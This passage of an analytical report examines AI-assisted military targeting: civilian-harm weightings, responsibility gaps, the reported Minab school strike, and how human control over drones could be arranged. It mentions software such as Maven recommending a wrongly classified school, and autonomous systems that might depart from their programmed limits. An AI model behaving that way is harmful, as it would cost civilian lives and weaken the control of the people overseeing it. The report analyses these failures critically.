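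A third danger is that people set weights once and forget them. A commander might set V at 5 on a morning when rockets are hitting the town. If a ceasefire begins two days later, destroying a launcher may be worth far less and could restart the fighting, but the software will keep using 5 until somebody changes it. Weights could expire after a day, or whenever the rules of engagement change, but this would help much less if commanders renewed them without reconsidering them.

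Omand expects weighted systems to make fewer errors than people do, but offers no measurements. Logging the weights would not make the whole recommendation transparent, because the probabilities behind it may come from neural networks that are hard to inspect. An auditor could see that V was 5 but might not be able to tell why the software predicted 0.6 deaths instead of 2.

Omand's most persuasive example is a warship with seconds to respond to a swarm of drones. Few civilians are likely to be near the ship, so the choice of V hardly affects the answer. He acknowledges that fighting at sea raises easier ethical questions than fighting in a crowded city. The proposal therefore works best where there is the least civilian harm to weigh against military gain, and the farmhouse is a much harder case.

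### Moral advice from a robot

Commanders who set the weights may themselves take advice from software. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such advice changes moral choices. The participants were 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months on command exercises with an adviser that helped to gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

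The cadets then considered an imaginary war with five options, ranging from one in which all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live (about 6 million deaths) to one in which all the civilians would die and all the soldiers would live (about 4 million). The cadets first chose alone. They chose again after their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and a third time after the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

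After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48 per cent) changed their choice. The rate was almost the same for both kinds of adviser: 20 of 41 with the robot and 10 of 21 with the person. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 (93 per cent) changed again. The advice only drew attention to a different value and contained no new facts about the war.

Some cadets openly resisted the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Very few said they were simply following their adviser, and most gave reasons of their own, such as saving the most lives or protecting people who had not signed up to fight. If advice works by changing which reasons seem important, a commander may sincerely deny that it influenced them.

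The experiment has several weaknesses. It had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers merely because the researchers asked again. The recommendations also came in a fixed order. Most cadets initially leaned towards protecting civilians or towards a compromise, and 16 of the 30 who changed ended up exactly where they had begun. The second change may therefore show cadets returning to their own view more than obeying an adviser. With only 62 participants, the similar rates do not prove that robots and people are equally persuasive, since the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The cadets were also choosing between millions of imaginary deaths, which is very different from deciding about one house.

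Tossell and colleagues recommend that systems present competing values at the same time. At the farmhouse, a display could show that striking now is 30 percentage points more likely to destroy the launcher but is expected to cause 0.5 more civilian deaths. Showing only the first figure would be accurate but would push the commander towards a strike.

### Twenty strikes that each pass

Even if every strike is well judged, the campaign as a whole may not be. Suppose a force has a limit of one expected civilian death per strike and approves 20 strikes in a valley, each with 0.5 expected civilian deaths. Each strike is within the limit, but together they can be expected to kill 10 civilians.

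The total can also hide a likely disaster. If an estimate of 0.5 civilian deaths means a 10 per cent chance of killing a family of five, each officer can truthfully say that the strike will probably harm no civilians. Yet the chance that at least one of the 20 strikes kills a family is 88 per cent. An officer who sees one request at a time has no reason to consider the combined risk that people in the valley face from all 20.

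Strikes may also have consequences that do not appear in any estimate. Villagers who have lost relatives may stop reporting where the armed group hides its launchers, or may join the group. A neighbouring state may close its airspace or enter the war. Such effects may build up slowly and then appear suddenly, so it would be misleading to divide the harm equally among the strikes. The proportionality rule applies to each attack, so it does not determine whether a campaign is wise.

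In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that if software speeds up targeting until nobody has time to consider whether a lawful strike should go ahead, an army may win more engagements but lose the legitimacy on which its alliances depend. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike a target lawfully, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. No fixed rule resolves the policy adviser's question. Summers points out that a lawful strike can still anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, divide a coalition, or lead local people to stop cooperating with the force.

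Summers argues that Western forces can keep using the software but cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He wants allied governments to redesign that oversight and agree now which judgements must stay with people. He also wants the technology that speeds up targeting to improve oversight. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* raises the concern that software that only advises can contribute to more collateral damage or unintended escalation, even while a person remains formally in control.

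Software is poorly suited to predicting these effects. Engineers can test a blast model against many explosions, but few coalitions have split over an air strike, and each split had several causes. A program could estimate the probability that the next strike will turn a village against the force, but nobody would have the records to check whether such probabilities were accurate.

### Can speed and precision save lives?

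Supporters of faster targeting reply that prolonging a war also kills people. A force that finds launchers sooner may stop rockets from hitting the town, and an enemy that loses its weapons quickly may give up earlier. Accurate missiles can also replace heavier bombardment. On this view, a commander must weigh the deaths 20 strikes would cause against those they might prevent.

The argument is sound in principle, but it depends on how the strikes affect the length of the war. Suppose the war kills 30 civilians a month in and around the valley, not counting those killed by the strikes, and the 20 strikes kill 10. If the strikes end the fighting ten days earlier, they save about as many civilians as they kill. If they end it a month earlier, they save 20 more than they kill. But if they bring the armed group new recruits and prolong the war by ten days, they lead to 20 civilian deaths in total.

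Most of the evidence for the benefits of speed concerns the strikes themselves. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that rapid use of AI has shortened the time from detecting a target to firing at it and reduced analysts' workload. These are real gains, but neither shows that a war ended sooner. The count of 13,000 targets struck in the war with Iran also does not show what the strikes achieved.

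Earlier experience gives some reason to doubt that faster targeting works. During the Vietnam War, American forces used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos and attack North Vietnamese supplies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), this expensive project was at best mildly successful, and the enemy easily fooled it. The Carnegie Endowment adds that even by the end of the Cold War there was no conclusive evidence that systematic targeting had produced concrete effects against enemies. This history shows that armed forces can invest in faster targeting for decades without establishing that it works, although the approach may be more effective now that sensors and missiles are far better.

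Somebody must check during a campaign whether it is shortening the war, and somebody must be willing to stop it if it is not. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that AI has made time less scarce in headquarters and that the scarcest resource is now the willingness to say no. A commander who receives a request for a lawful, well-planned strike every few minutes needs a reason to refuse one, and may not find it in the individual request.

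Software could help supply that reason by keeping a running total for each valley. It could add up the expected civilian deaths from every approved strike, show them beside the deaths investigators have confirmed, and alert the commander and the policy adviser when the expected total reaches a figure they chose in advance. With a threshold of five expected deaths and 0.5 per strike, the alert would come after the tenth strike. The commander could then compare the strikes with the number of rockets still hitting the town. If the armed group has replaced every launcher within days, destroying the eleventh will achieve less than the commander assumed for the first, so V should fall.

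## Responsibility: who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose a missile strike on the farmhouse lorry kills two drillers and a child in the house, and the lorry turns out to be a drilling rig. The commander gave the order, the sensor operator held the laser on the lorry, and the pilot released the missile. All three relied on a label from software. People who ask which of them is responsible may mean different things by "responsible".

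### Kinds of responsibility

| Kind | What it requires | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Helping to bring about the result, even innocently | An explanation of what happened |
| Moral | Some control over the result, and either knowledge of the risk or fault for not knowing it | Blame, and a duty to apologise or put things right |
| Criminal | An act the law forbids, with the state of mind the law specifies | Trial and punishment |
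| Command | Control over subordinates who commit a crime, a failure to prevent or punish it, and knowledge of it or fault for not knowing | Trial and punishment of the commander |
| State | A breach of international law by the state's forces or officials | Reparation, such as compensation |

The software can be one cause of the child's death, but it cannot bear any other kind of responsibility, because no legal system treats software as a person who can commit a crime or owe compensation.

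In criminal law, much depends on the officer's state of mind. An officer who knows the men are drillers and orders the strike anyway intends to kill civilians. An officer who sees a serious chance that they are drillers and fires regardless is reckless. A negligent officer misses something a careful one would have noticed, such as a mast under the tarpaulin. If the officer took every feasible precaution and nothing in view showed that the men were drillers, a court probably wouldn't punish anyone.

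Orenstein (2026), a retired US Army lawyer, writes in *When Intelligence Fails* that a war crime under the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence does not qualify. Orenstein points to a lower threshold in American military law, under which service members commit an offence if they neglect a duty they knew or should have known about.

Under the Rome Statute's rule of command responsibility, military commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order if they should have known that their forces were committing them and failed to act. But a subordinate must have committed a crime. If a drone picks out the drillers by itself, and nobody meant it to attack civilians, there may be no such crime. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander committed a crime directly by launching the drone.

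A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. It acts through its armed forces, so when a crew breaks the law of war, the state does too. States often pay compensation without accepting that they broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Iran Air 655, but it did not admit legal liability.

### The responsibility gap

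A responsibility gap is the alleged case in which a machine causes a wrong for which nobody can fairly hold any person responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerns machines that learn, whether or not they are weapons. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
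2. A machine that goes on learning in use changes its behaviour in ways that neither its makers nor its operators can predict.
3. So nobody has enough control over some of the things it does.
4. So nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias thought society would either have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

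Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender, and asks who could answer for their deaths:

1. A war is just only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, if they told the buyers that the machine might choose wrong targets. An autonomous machine is also supposed to make choices that its programmers did not foresee.
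3. The commander cannot, because the machine chose the target and the commander's orders did not determine its choice.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer.
5. So nobody can, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Sparrow defends it by saying that we owe even our enemies enough respect that someone should accept responsibility for killing them.

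Neither argument fits most of today's drones well. A drone with terminal guidance follows a target that a pilot has marked. Developers usually fix a vehicle detector's settings before a mission, so any surprises come mainly from differences between the world and its training pictures, not from anything it has learned since. Matthias's second premise better fits AI agents that remember earlier runs. The Russian drone that exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia comes closer to Sparrow's case, if it did choose its exact target. But people reportedly trained it and chose the petrol station, so there are still people to hold responsible.

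### Three replies

One reply is that commanders answer for choosing to use the weapon, even if they could not predict what it would do on a particular flight. Suppose a drone that selects its own targets attacks the wrong one 2 per cent of the time. An officer who launches 200 of them should expect about four wrongful attacks, and can be 98 per cent sure of at least one, without knowing which flights will go wrong. On this view, people can be responsible without having detailed control, just as someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is to blame for the bites without having chosen which child it would bite.

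The case for holding the officer responsible is weaker when the officer has behaved well. If engineers tested the drone thoroughly, the officer kept it away from civilians, and it still killed a shepherd whom nobody could have expected there, the officer may deserve no blame. Sparrow's supporters would call this a responsibility gap. Critics can answer that people have always killed by honest mistake in war, and that a careful artillery crew might have killed the same shepherd. The two sides still disagree about whether it matters that no person chose the shepherd as a target, even wrongly.

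The state can also be held responsible, since it can owe reparation whatever any individual intended. This could provide compensation for the shepherd's family, but it does less for people who want a person to be blamed or punished, and it still requires a breach of the law. Orenstein notes that the United States considers an attack lawful if the attackers reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was lawful. On that view, the state might owe nothing for a reasonable mistake made by software and crew together.

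Finally, sharing responsibility for a wrongful strike does not reduce anyone's blame. If four people each skip a check that would have stopped the strike, each is fully to blame for skipping it, even though the other three also failed.

People who share a duty all remain responsible for it, but sharing it can make each of them less careful. Suppose a wrong record passes four people in turn, and each would catch it half the time by checking properly. About 6 per cent of wrong records would get past all four. If each person assumes that the others are checking, and so catches only one in ten, about 66 per cent would get through, making the system far more dangerous. A force can reduce this danger by naming one person who must confirm a particular detail, such as how old the record is.

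### When the nearest operator takes the blame

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. These operators may protect the reputation of the technology and its makers by taking the blame for accidents they could barely control.

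One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots who were used to supervising it suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, but the aircraft's design and their training had left them badly prepared.

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 could easily have become a moral crumple zone, because they had about a minute to question a wrong label. But the British inquiry looked beyond their decision and also found fault with the software, the equipment and their training.

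Elish's point does not excuse every operator. The Predator crew over Uruzgan had hours to watch the convoy and played down reports of children that they could have passed on accurately. To judge blame, investigators need to ask what the operator could have seen, how long they had, and what would have happened if they had refused. An operator at the farmhouse who watched the lorry for two hours deserves much more blame than one who had four seconds and no video.

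Requiring a person to approve every strike can make it harder to hold the right people responsible for a wrongful one. The rule creates a record of who approved each strike, which is useful if that person was able to examine the target. But if the job requires an officer to approve dozens of strikes an hour, that officer's approval mainly protects whoever set the pace from blame.

### Must whoever decides be able to answer for it?

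Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if a commander accepted the blame for every death. They hold that killing a person requires a reason that the killer could defend to the victim's family. Whoever decides to kill, they say, must be able to understand that reason, stand by it, and feel guilt if it was a bad one. On this view, software must not make the decision, however accurate it is, because it cannot answer for the killing even if it logs why it fired.

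The main objection is that the person who answers for a strike need not be the one who finally selects the target. An artillery officer who shells a map square does not choose which soldiers in it will die. If that is acceptable because the officer answers for the order to fire, it may also be acceptable to launch a drone into an area that holds only enemy vehicles. Supporters of the argument reply that a shell does not select anyone, whereas a drone that attacks one man and not four others has selected him, and nobody had a reason for choosing that man. The two sides disagree about whether selection by software is a moral decision or only a more complicated way for a weapon to reach its target.

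Another objection is that requiring a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths. If crews wrongly killed ten civilians in every hundred strikes and software killed five, the requirement would lead to five more deaths per hundred strikes. Its supporters would have to accept those deaths or deny the figures. Nobody has produced such figures for realistic operations, so the objection is hypothetical for now.

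People who can answer for a killing often don't. The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the US air war in the Middle East since 2014. None of the deadly failures that the newspaper singled out, including the killing of the child in Ramadi, led to a finding of wrongdoing. If people have the right to decide because they can answer for their decisions, they should at least have to explain themselves when a strike goes wrong.

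According to the argument from dignity, people, including enemy soldiers, deserve to be recognised as people by whoever kills them. On this view, software that matches a man to a pattern treats him as an object to be sorted, and so wrongs him even if he was a lawful target whom any soldier would have killed.

Critics answer that killing with older weapons is no more dignified. A landmine cannot recognise its victims, and neither can a gunner who fires at coordinates from 20 kilometres away. Soldiers who do see their victims sometimes kill them out of hatred, which is not respectful either. A villager might also care more about which method is less likely to kill their family than about who makes the choice. Supporters can reply that mines are a poor example for critics to use, since most states have banned those that target people, and that one undignified way of killing, however common,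 does not justify another.

The argument also applies to some strikes that a person approves. If an officer spends 72 seconds on a request and sees only the word "enemy", it is hard to say how the officer has recognised the man on the road any more than a machine would. Dignity seems to require that somebody had the chance to notice him as a person, which approval alone does not guarantee.

### The school in Minab

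On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Although this was not a drone strike, this report includes it because it is a well-documented case of AI-assisted targeting in which people approved the attack, and because a drone could have attacked the same wrong target based on the same records.

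Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April the local prosecutor gave a total of 156, replacing an earlier Iranian figure of 168 that many articles still repeat. Video and fragments point to American Tomahawk cruise missiles, which, according to Orenstein, no other country in the war is known to have. A preliminary American inquiry found US forces likely responsible, but the US government has not formally accepted blame. It has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

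The school stood beside that base and had once been part of it. Orenstein writes that a fence separated the two between 2013 and 2016, and that commercial satellite images showed the change. The school also had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains American target records, still classified the building as military.

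The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst noticed the change and in 2019 recorded it in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing faults in the system.

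The most serious allegation is that, in the days just before the war, senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Cohen attributes this to CNN's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the platform that staff used to develop targets. The sources are unnamed, and the Pentagon has published nothing that confirms or refutes their account.

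Maven's role is also in dispute. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people rather than AI. Bloomberg later reported, citing people involved in the internal review, that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets and that some US Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises that report and adds that David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision, though this is his opinion rather than a finding of the inquiry.

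These accounts are compatible. People could have left a false record in the database, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and other people could have accepted that recommendation. In that case, the error originated in the database, but the software may have made an old entry look like a new judgement.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026), and the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate the Minab strike. The Pentagon's watchdog found that the department "may not comply" with its policy on civilian harm, The Intercept reported in May. Bloomberg's sources said civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the attack. Current and former staff told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a stronger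 team could have prevented civilian casualties in Iran.

A general from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's inquiry and submitted findings in April. Cohen reports that Central Command then kept them, and that by early July nobody had ordered the in-depth intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN, however, that the inquiry was meant to replace that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) covered the pressure from Congress in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections.

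A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council published its own conclusions in September. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. EconoTimes quotes the mission as naming a different crime, attacking a civilian object. The mission concluded that the Americans had aimed at the building the missiles hit, which does not mean that anybody knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the United States had acted recklessly and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

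Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compared target records with public maps might well have flagged the school. But if CNN's sources are right, the system had already produced warnings. Another automatic check will help only if commanders can no longer bypass it to save time.

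### From the database to the state

The DIA's data keepers have causal responsibility, since a correct entry would probably have kept the school off the list. Moral responsibility is harder to assign. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note did part of the job well, though it is unclear whether the analyst also had a duty to get the database changed. More of the blame falls on those who knew that the tool and the database were not connected and had the power to connect them, but did not. They were probably different people in different posts over many years.

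They would be difficult to prosecute. A war crimes charge would almost certainly fail because nobody has shown that they knew anyone would attack the building, let alone wanted children to die. Orenstein considers a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic if investigators can tie the failure to update the record to a particular person. But this offence applies only to service members, so a civilian analyst who neglected the same entry could not be charged with it.

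The **developers'** responsibility depends on how the software handled old records. If Maven's makers knew that many entries were out of date and displayed them without a date or warning, they share moral responsibility for the result. If they built in alerts that commanders dismissed, they have a much better defence. It is not publicly known whether the alerts were in Maven or in another program. Either way, Matthias's argument about machines that learn to behave unpredictably does not apply. In the reported failure, the software passed on a false record, as anyone who knew the state of the database could have predicted.

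The **analysts** at Central Command reportedly turned the DIA's record into target coordinates without checking it against current images. This could be negligence, and some could face a charge of dereliction. But the software and staff were supplying about 1,000 targets for the first day, and an inquiry would have to establish how much time each analyst had to check them. If a few junior analysts took all the blame for a pace their superiors had set, they would be a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

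Orenstein argues that a military lawyer reviewing the same old record would not have caught the mistake either, and sees this as evidence that the system failed rather than one person.

The **approving officer's** responsibility depends mainly on what the screen showed. An officer who saw "naval base", with no warning and no reason to doubt it, may have made an honest mistake. One who failed to ask how old the record was may have been negligent. One who saw an alert that the record was out of date, understood that civilians might now be there, and approved the strike anyway may have been reckless.

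According to reports, the warnings were about old intelligence and did not identify the building as a school, a difference that a defence lawyer would emphasise. But a commander who dismisses many general warnings takes a risk that can be estimated. Suppose 200 targets carried such an alert, and one in 100 of those sites had become civilian. The commander should expect two civilian sites among them, with an 87 per cent chance of at least one. The commander could therefore have known that a strike on a civilian site was likely, though not that it would be this school.

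The UN mission and Orenstein disagree about whether recklessness is legally enough for a war crime. The mission treated it as enough. Orenstein applied the Rome Statute, which requires intent and knowledge, and thought in March that a prosecution was unlikely to succeed on the facts then known. CNN later reported the bypassed warnings, which strengthen the case for recklessness but do not show that anyone knowingly attacked a school. A trial at the International Criminal Court would also face other obstacles because the United States is not a party to the statute.

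The second missile raises the separate question of whether anyone had time to reconsider after the first. Some survivors said it hit within a minute, which would have left almost no time. But a Red Crescent doctor described the principal moving pupils to a prayer room and calling their parents between the explosions. Orenstein, relying on early reports of three missiles, asks whether officers knew the result of the first strike before they launched the others, or had programmed all three in advance. If they had time to check the result and did not, that would be a separate failure to take precautions.

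The **senior commander** has moral responsibility for how the targeting process worked, including its pace and whether to add a further check. The Decoder reports that American doctrine includes an optional review of the intelligence behind a target, and that it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Criminal command responsibility is a poor fit, mainly because it requires a crime by subordinates, and there may be no war crime if all of them were merely negligent. The commander's knowledge is a smaller obstacle, because under the Rome Statute it is enough that a military commander should have known of the crime. Orenstein describes a stricter test, that the commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the statute applies that test to civilian superiors.

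Officials who cut the civilian protection staff have a different kind of moral responsibility. Nobody can prove that those specialists would have found the school, so it is uncertain whether the cuts helped cause these deaths. But people can be to blame for removing a safeguard even if nobody can prove it would have worked, just as an owner who removes a building's smoke alarms is to blame before any fire.

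The case against the **state** is the strongest, because it does not depend on finding one person who knew enough to be guilty. One part of the American government had noted in 2019 that the building had changed, and another approved an attack on it in 2026. A criminal court would struggle to combine one person's knowledge with another's decision, but the law of state responsibility can treat both as the conduct of the United States. Even on the American view that a reasonable, good-faith mistake is lawful, the government would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a record that its own analyst had contradicted. Orenstein regards the failure to verify the target as a breach separate from the attack on a civilian object.

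If the United States broke the law, it owes reparation, which the UN mission has called for. Orenstein argues that the country must also investigate and publish its findings. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting of the strike, although an American official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Individual guilt depends mainly on who saw the warnings, how specific they were, and who decided to go ahead. Pentagon investigators have already interviewed the people who can answer these questions.

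## Human control: where in the process a person should decide

People reportedly approved the strike on Minab, and it still hit a school, so requiring a person to take part in an attack is not enough. A force also has to choose when that person decides, what they can see then and whether they can still change the outcome. An officer could decide about the farmhouse lorry just before the missile leaves the aircraft, or hours earlier, by telling a drone what it may attack and where. Governments could decide years earlier by forbidding some kinds of attack.

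### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition. Most definitions require the people who use a weapon to understand how it works, foresee what it is likely to do where they use it, and be able to affect its use of force. Enemark adds that somebody must be able to override the software in time to prevent unintended harm. For example, a person may need time to check whether the software has tagged a target correctly, or to review its damage estimate.

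Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Enemark thinks the word "appropriate" at least rules out the idea that any human involvement at all is enough, and lets the right amount vary with the circumstances.

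A person can exercise judgement without having control. Suppose an officer studies a valley for an hour, concludes that only an armed group uses a certain track, and sends a drone to attack any launcher it finds there. The officer has used judgement, but if the radio link fails, nobody can change what the drone does. A supervisor who can stop an attack but has seen no video has some control but almost no basis for judgement.

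Neither standard specifies when a person must decide. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons asked governments whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target by itself. If they can, the officer who studied the track may have met both standards.

The directive is more specific about weapons that act under supervision, which seem to include uncrewed wingmen. Enemark quotes its requirement that operators be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". At the farmhouse, the first missile could kill a family, so a supervisor would have to step in before it hit.

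### Four arrangements at the farmhouse

The table compares four ways of giving people a say over the attack on the lorry.

| Arrangement | What the person must know | Time needed | Communications needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | What the lorry is, who is near it now, and whether the strike is worth the expected harm | Usually minutes per strike | Video or reports to the officer, and a link for the order |
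| Supervision with a veto | What the software is about to attack, and any reason to stop it | Enough to notice a mistake and turn the weapon away | A link that works until the last moment for stopping |
| Limits set before launch | Who and what may be in the area during the whole mission, and how the drone will react to them | Minutes or hours of planning | None after launch |
| Ban on some uses | Whether the planned attack is a banned one | Years to negotiate, but little on the day | None |

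If an officer must **approve each strike**, a Reaper drone can't fire its missile at an enemy launcher until the officer says yes. A broken link or a slow reply stops the attack, which protects a family near the launcher but may let the launcher fire at a town again. This form of control also fails if requests arrive so fast that the officer approves them without checking them.

With a **veto**, the software announces that it will attack the lorry in 30 seconds and goes ahead unless somebody objects. If one announcement in 20 reaches an officer who is busy, five attacks in 100 go ahead without anyone having examined them, whereas those five would have to wait if each strike needed approval. A broken link also lets attacks go ahead unexamined, unless the drone abandons its attack whenever it loses contact. An enemy with a good jammer could then stop every attack.

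**Limits set before launch** might let a drone attack one rocket launcher on the valley road between 14.00 and 15.00, and never within 200 metres of a building. These limits would protect the lorry beside the farmhouse but not on the open road. If 50 civilian lorries use the road in that hour and the drone's detector has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, there is a 64 per cent chance that it flags at least one. If the permission lasted only six minutes and five lorries passed, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

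Such limits may not hold if the software can depart from its instructions. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that complex systems can behave in ways nobody programmed, which could corrupt the goals of battle-management software.

A government **ban** on autonomous attacks on people would take some decisions away from the officer on duty. A drone acting alone could not legally target the two men, but the ban would not rule out attacking the lorry and killing the men beside it. Such a ban would also be hard to verify. Ukrainian soldiers said their Bumblebee drones could attack with or without a pilot, so inspecting one on the ground would not show how a unit uses it.

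### Carey's proposal: ratings, maps and permissions that expire

In an August 2026 Lieber Institute article, Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, made the most detailed recent proposal for setting limits before launch. He calls the rule that a person must approve every lethal attack "effectively dead". A Ukrainian commander he cites describes a kill zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front, where jamming routinely cuts communication links. Operators also say there are more attacks than they can properly review. Carey writes that an officer is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature" when approving its targets within seconds.

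Commanders remain responsible for these attacks, so Carey wants to tie their responsibility to decisions they still have time to make. One such decision is which program to use. A program sets the kinds of target a system may attack, the rules it must follow and how far it may act alone. Commanders of Aegis warships already choose among such programs instead of approving every interception. Omand's weights would be another way to write a program.

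Carey gives three reasons why choosing a program is not enough for attack drones. The right program for a fast swarm may change from one block to the next. A single drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy ground in one flight, and a program cautious enough for the village would waste most of the benefit of autonomy elsewhere. Commanders cannot change the program in flight if the link to the drone is down.

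He therefore adds a map. Testers would give each system a certified rating for how reliably it carries out each program. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and limit what a system with a given rating may do there and for how long. Staff would load the map before launch, and the drone would follow it using its own clock and navigation, changing programs whenever it crossed a boundary. When a permission expired, the drone would fall back to its most restrictive mode until somebody loaded a new one.

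A map of the valley might look like this:

| Cell | Risk | What a drone rated for launchers may do | Permission expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry riverbed | Low: no known civilians or friendly troops | Find and attack launchers alone | 14.30 |
| Valley road | Medium: some civilian traffic | Attack alone only with a higher rating | 14.10 |
| Farmhouse and yard | High: perhaps a family | Search and report, but attack only if a person approves | 15.00 |

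Carey would let a system with a high enough rating choose its targets without a human decision, even in the map's most dangerous cells, such as one that contains a hospital.

The idea builds on methods armed forces already use, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes", which open and close blocks of territory to attack at set times. It would also leave a record, so if a drone killed drillers in the riverbed, investigators could see who had classified the cell, when, and for how long. They could then ask whether the classification was right at the time and whether the drone deserved its rating.

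Carey accepts that certification will never be perfect and that the main task is to make the map accurate and update it as the battle moves. He expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells in real time and would welcome AI-drafted maps, as long as people decide on the programs and the cells.

### Civilians who arrive after the map

Suppose an officer correctly judges at 14.00 that a riverbed is empty of civilians and lets a drone attack launchers there until 14.30. At 14.10 a family drives in to collect water. If the link to the drone is down, nobody can cancel the permission. The drone might recognise the family and hold its fire, but software would then be deciding who is at risk.

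Shorter permissions reduce this danger but create more work, because people must renew them more often. The table assumes that a stretch of front 50 kilometres long and 25 kilometres deep is divided into 1,250 cells of one square kilometre, and that each renewal takes a person two minutes.

| Length of permission | Distance a person can walk | Distance a car can drive at 50 km/h | Renewals per hour | Staff needed at any one time |
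|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 420 metres | 4.2 kilometres | 15,000 | 500 |
| 30 minutes | 2.5 kilometres | 25 kilometres | 2,500 | 83 |
| 6 hours | 30 kilometres | 300 kilometres | 208 | 7 |

Seven people could keep the map up to date if permissions lasted six hours, but in that time civilians could arrive from almost anywhere in the region. Five-minute permissions would be much safer but would require more decisions than most forces could review. Carey says commanders can choose cells large enough for careful review. If each cell covered 25 square kilometres, officers would have only 50 to renew, but a single farmhouse would make a whole cell high-risk unless an officer ignored it.

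A real map would need fewer renewals than this, because commanders would open only some cells to autonomous attacks and could watch the roads leading into them. They could also close any cells where refugees were moving. But a record of who opened the riverbed does little to protect the family, though it helps investigators after their deaths.

### Drones that do not know where they are

A drone that cannot use satellite navigation gradually loses track of its position. Carey treats this drift as something engineers can measure, and would not certify a drone for autonomous attacks in a cell if its position were too uncertain for that cell.

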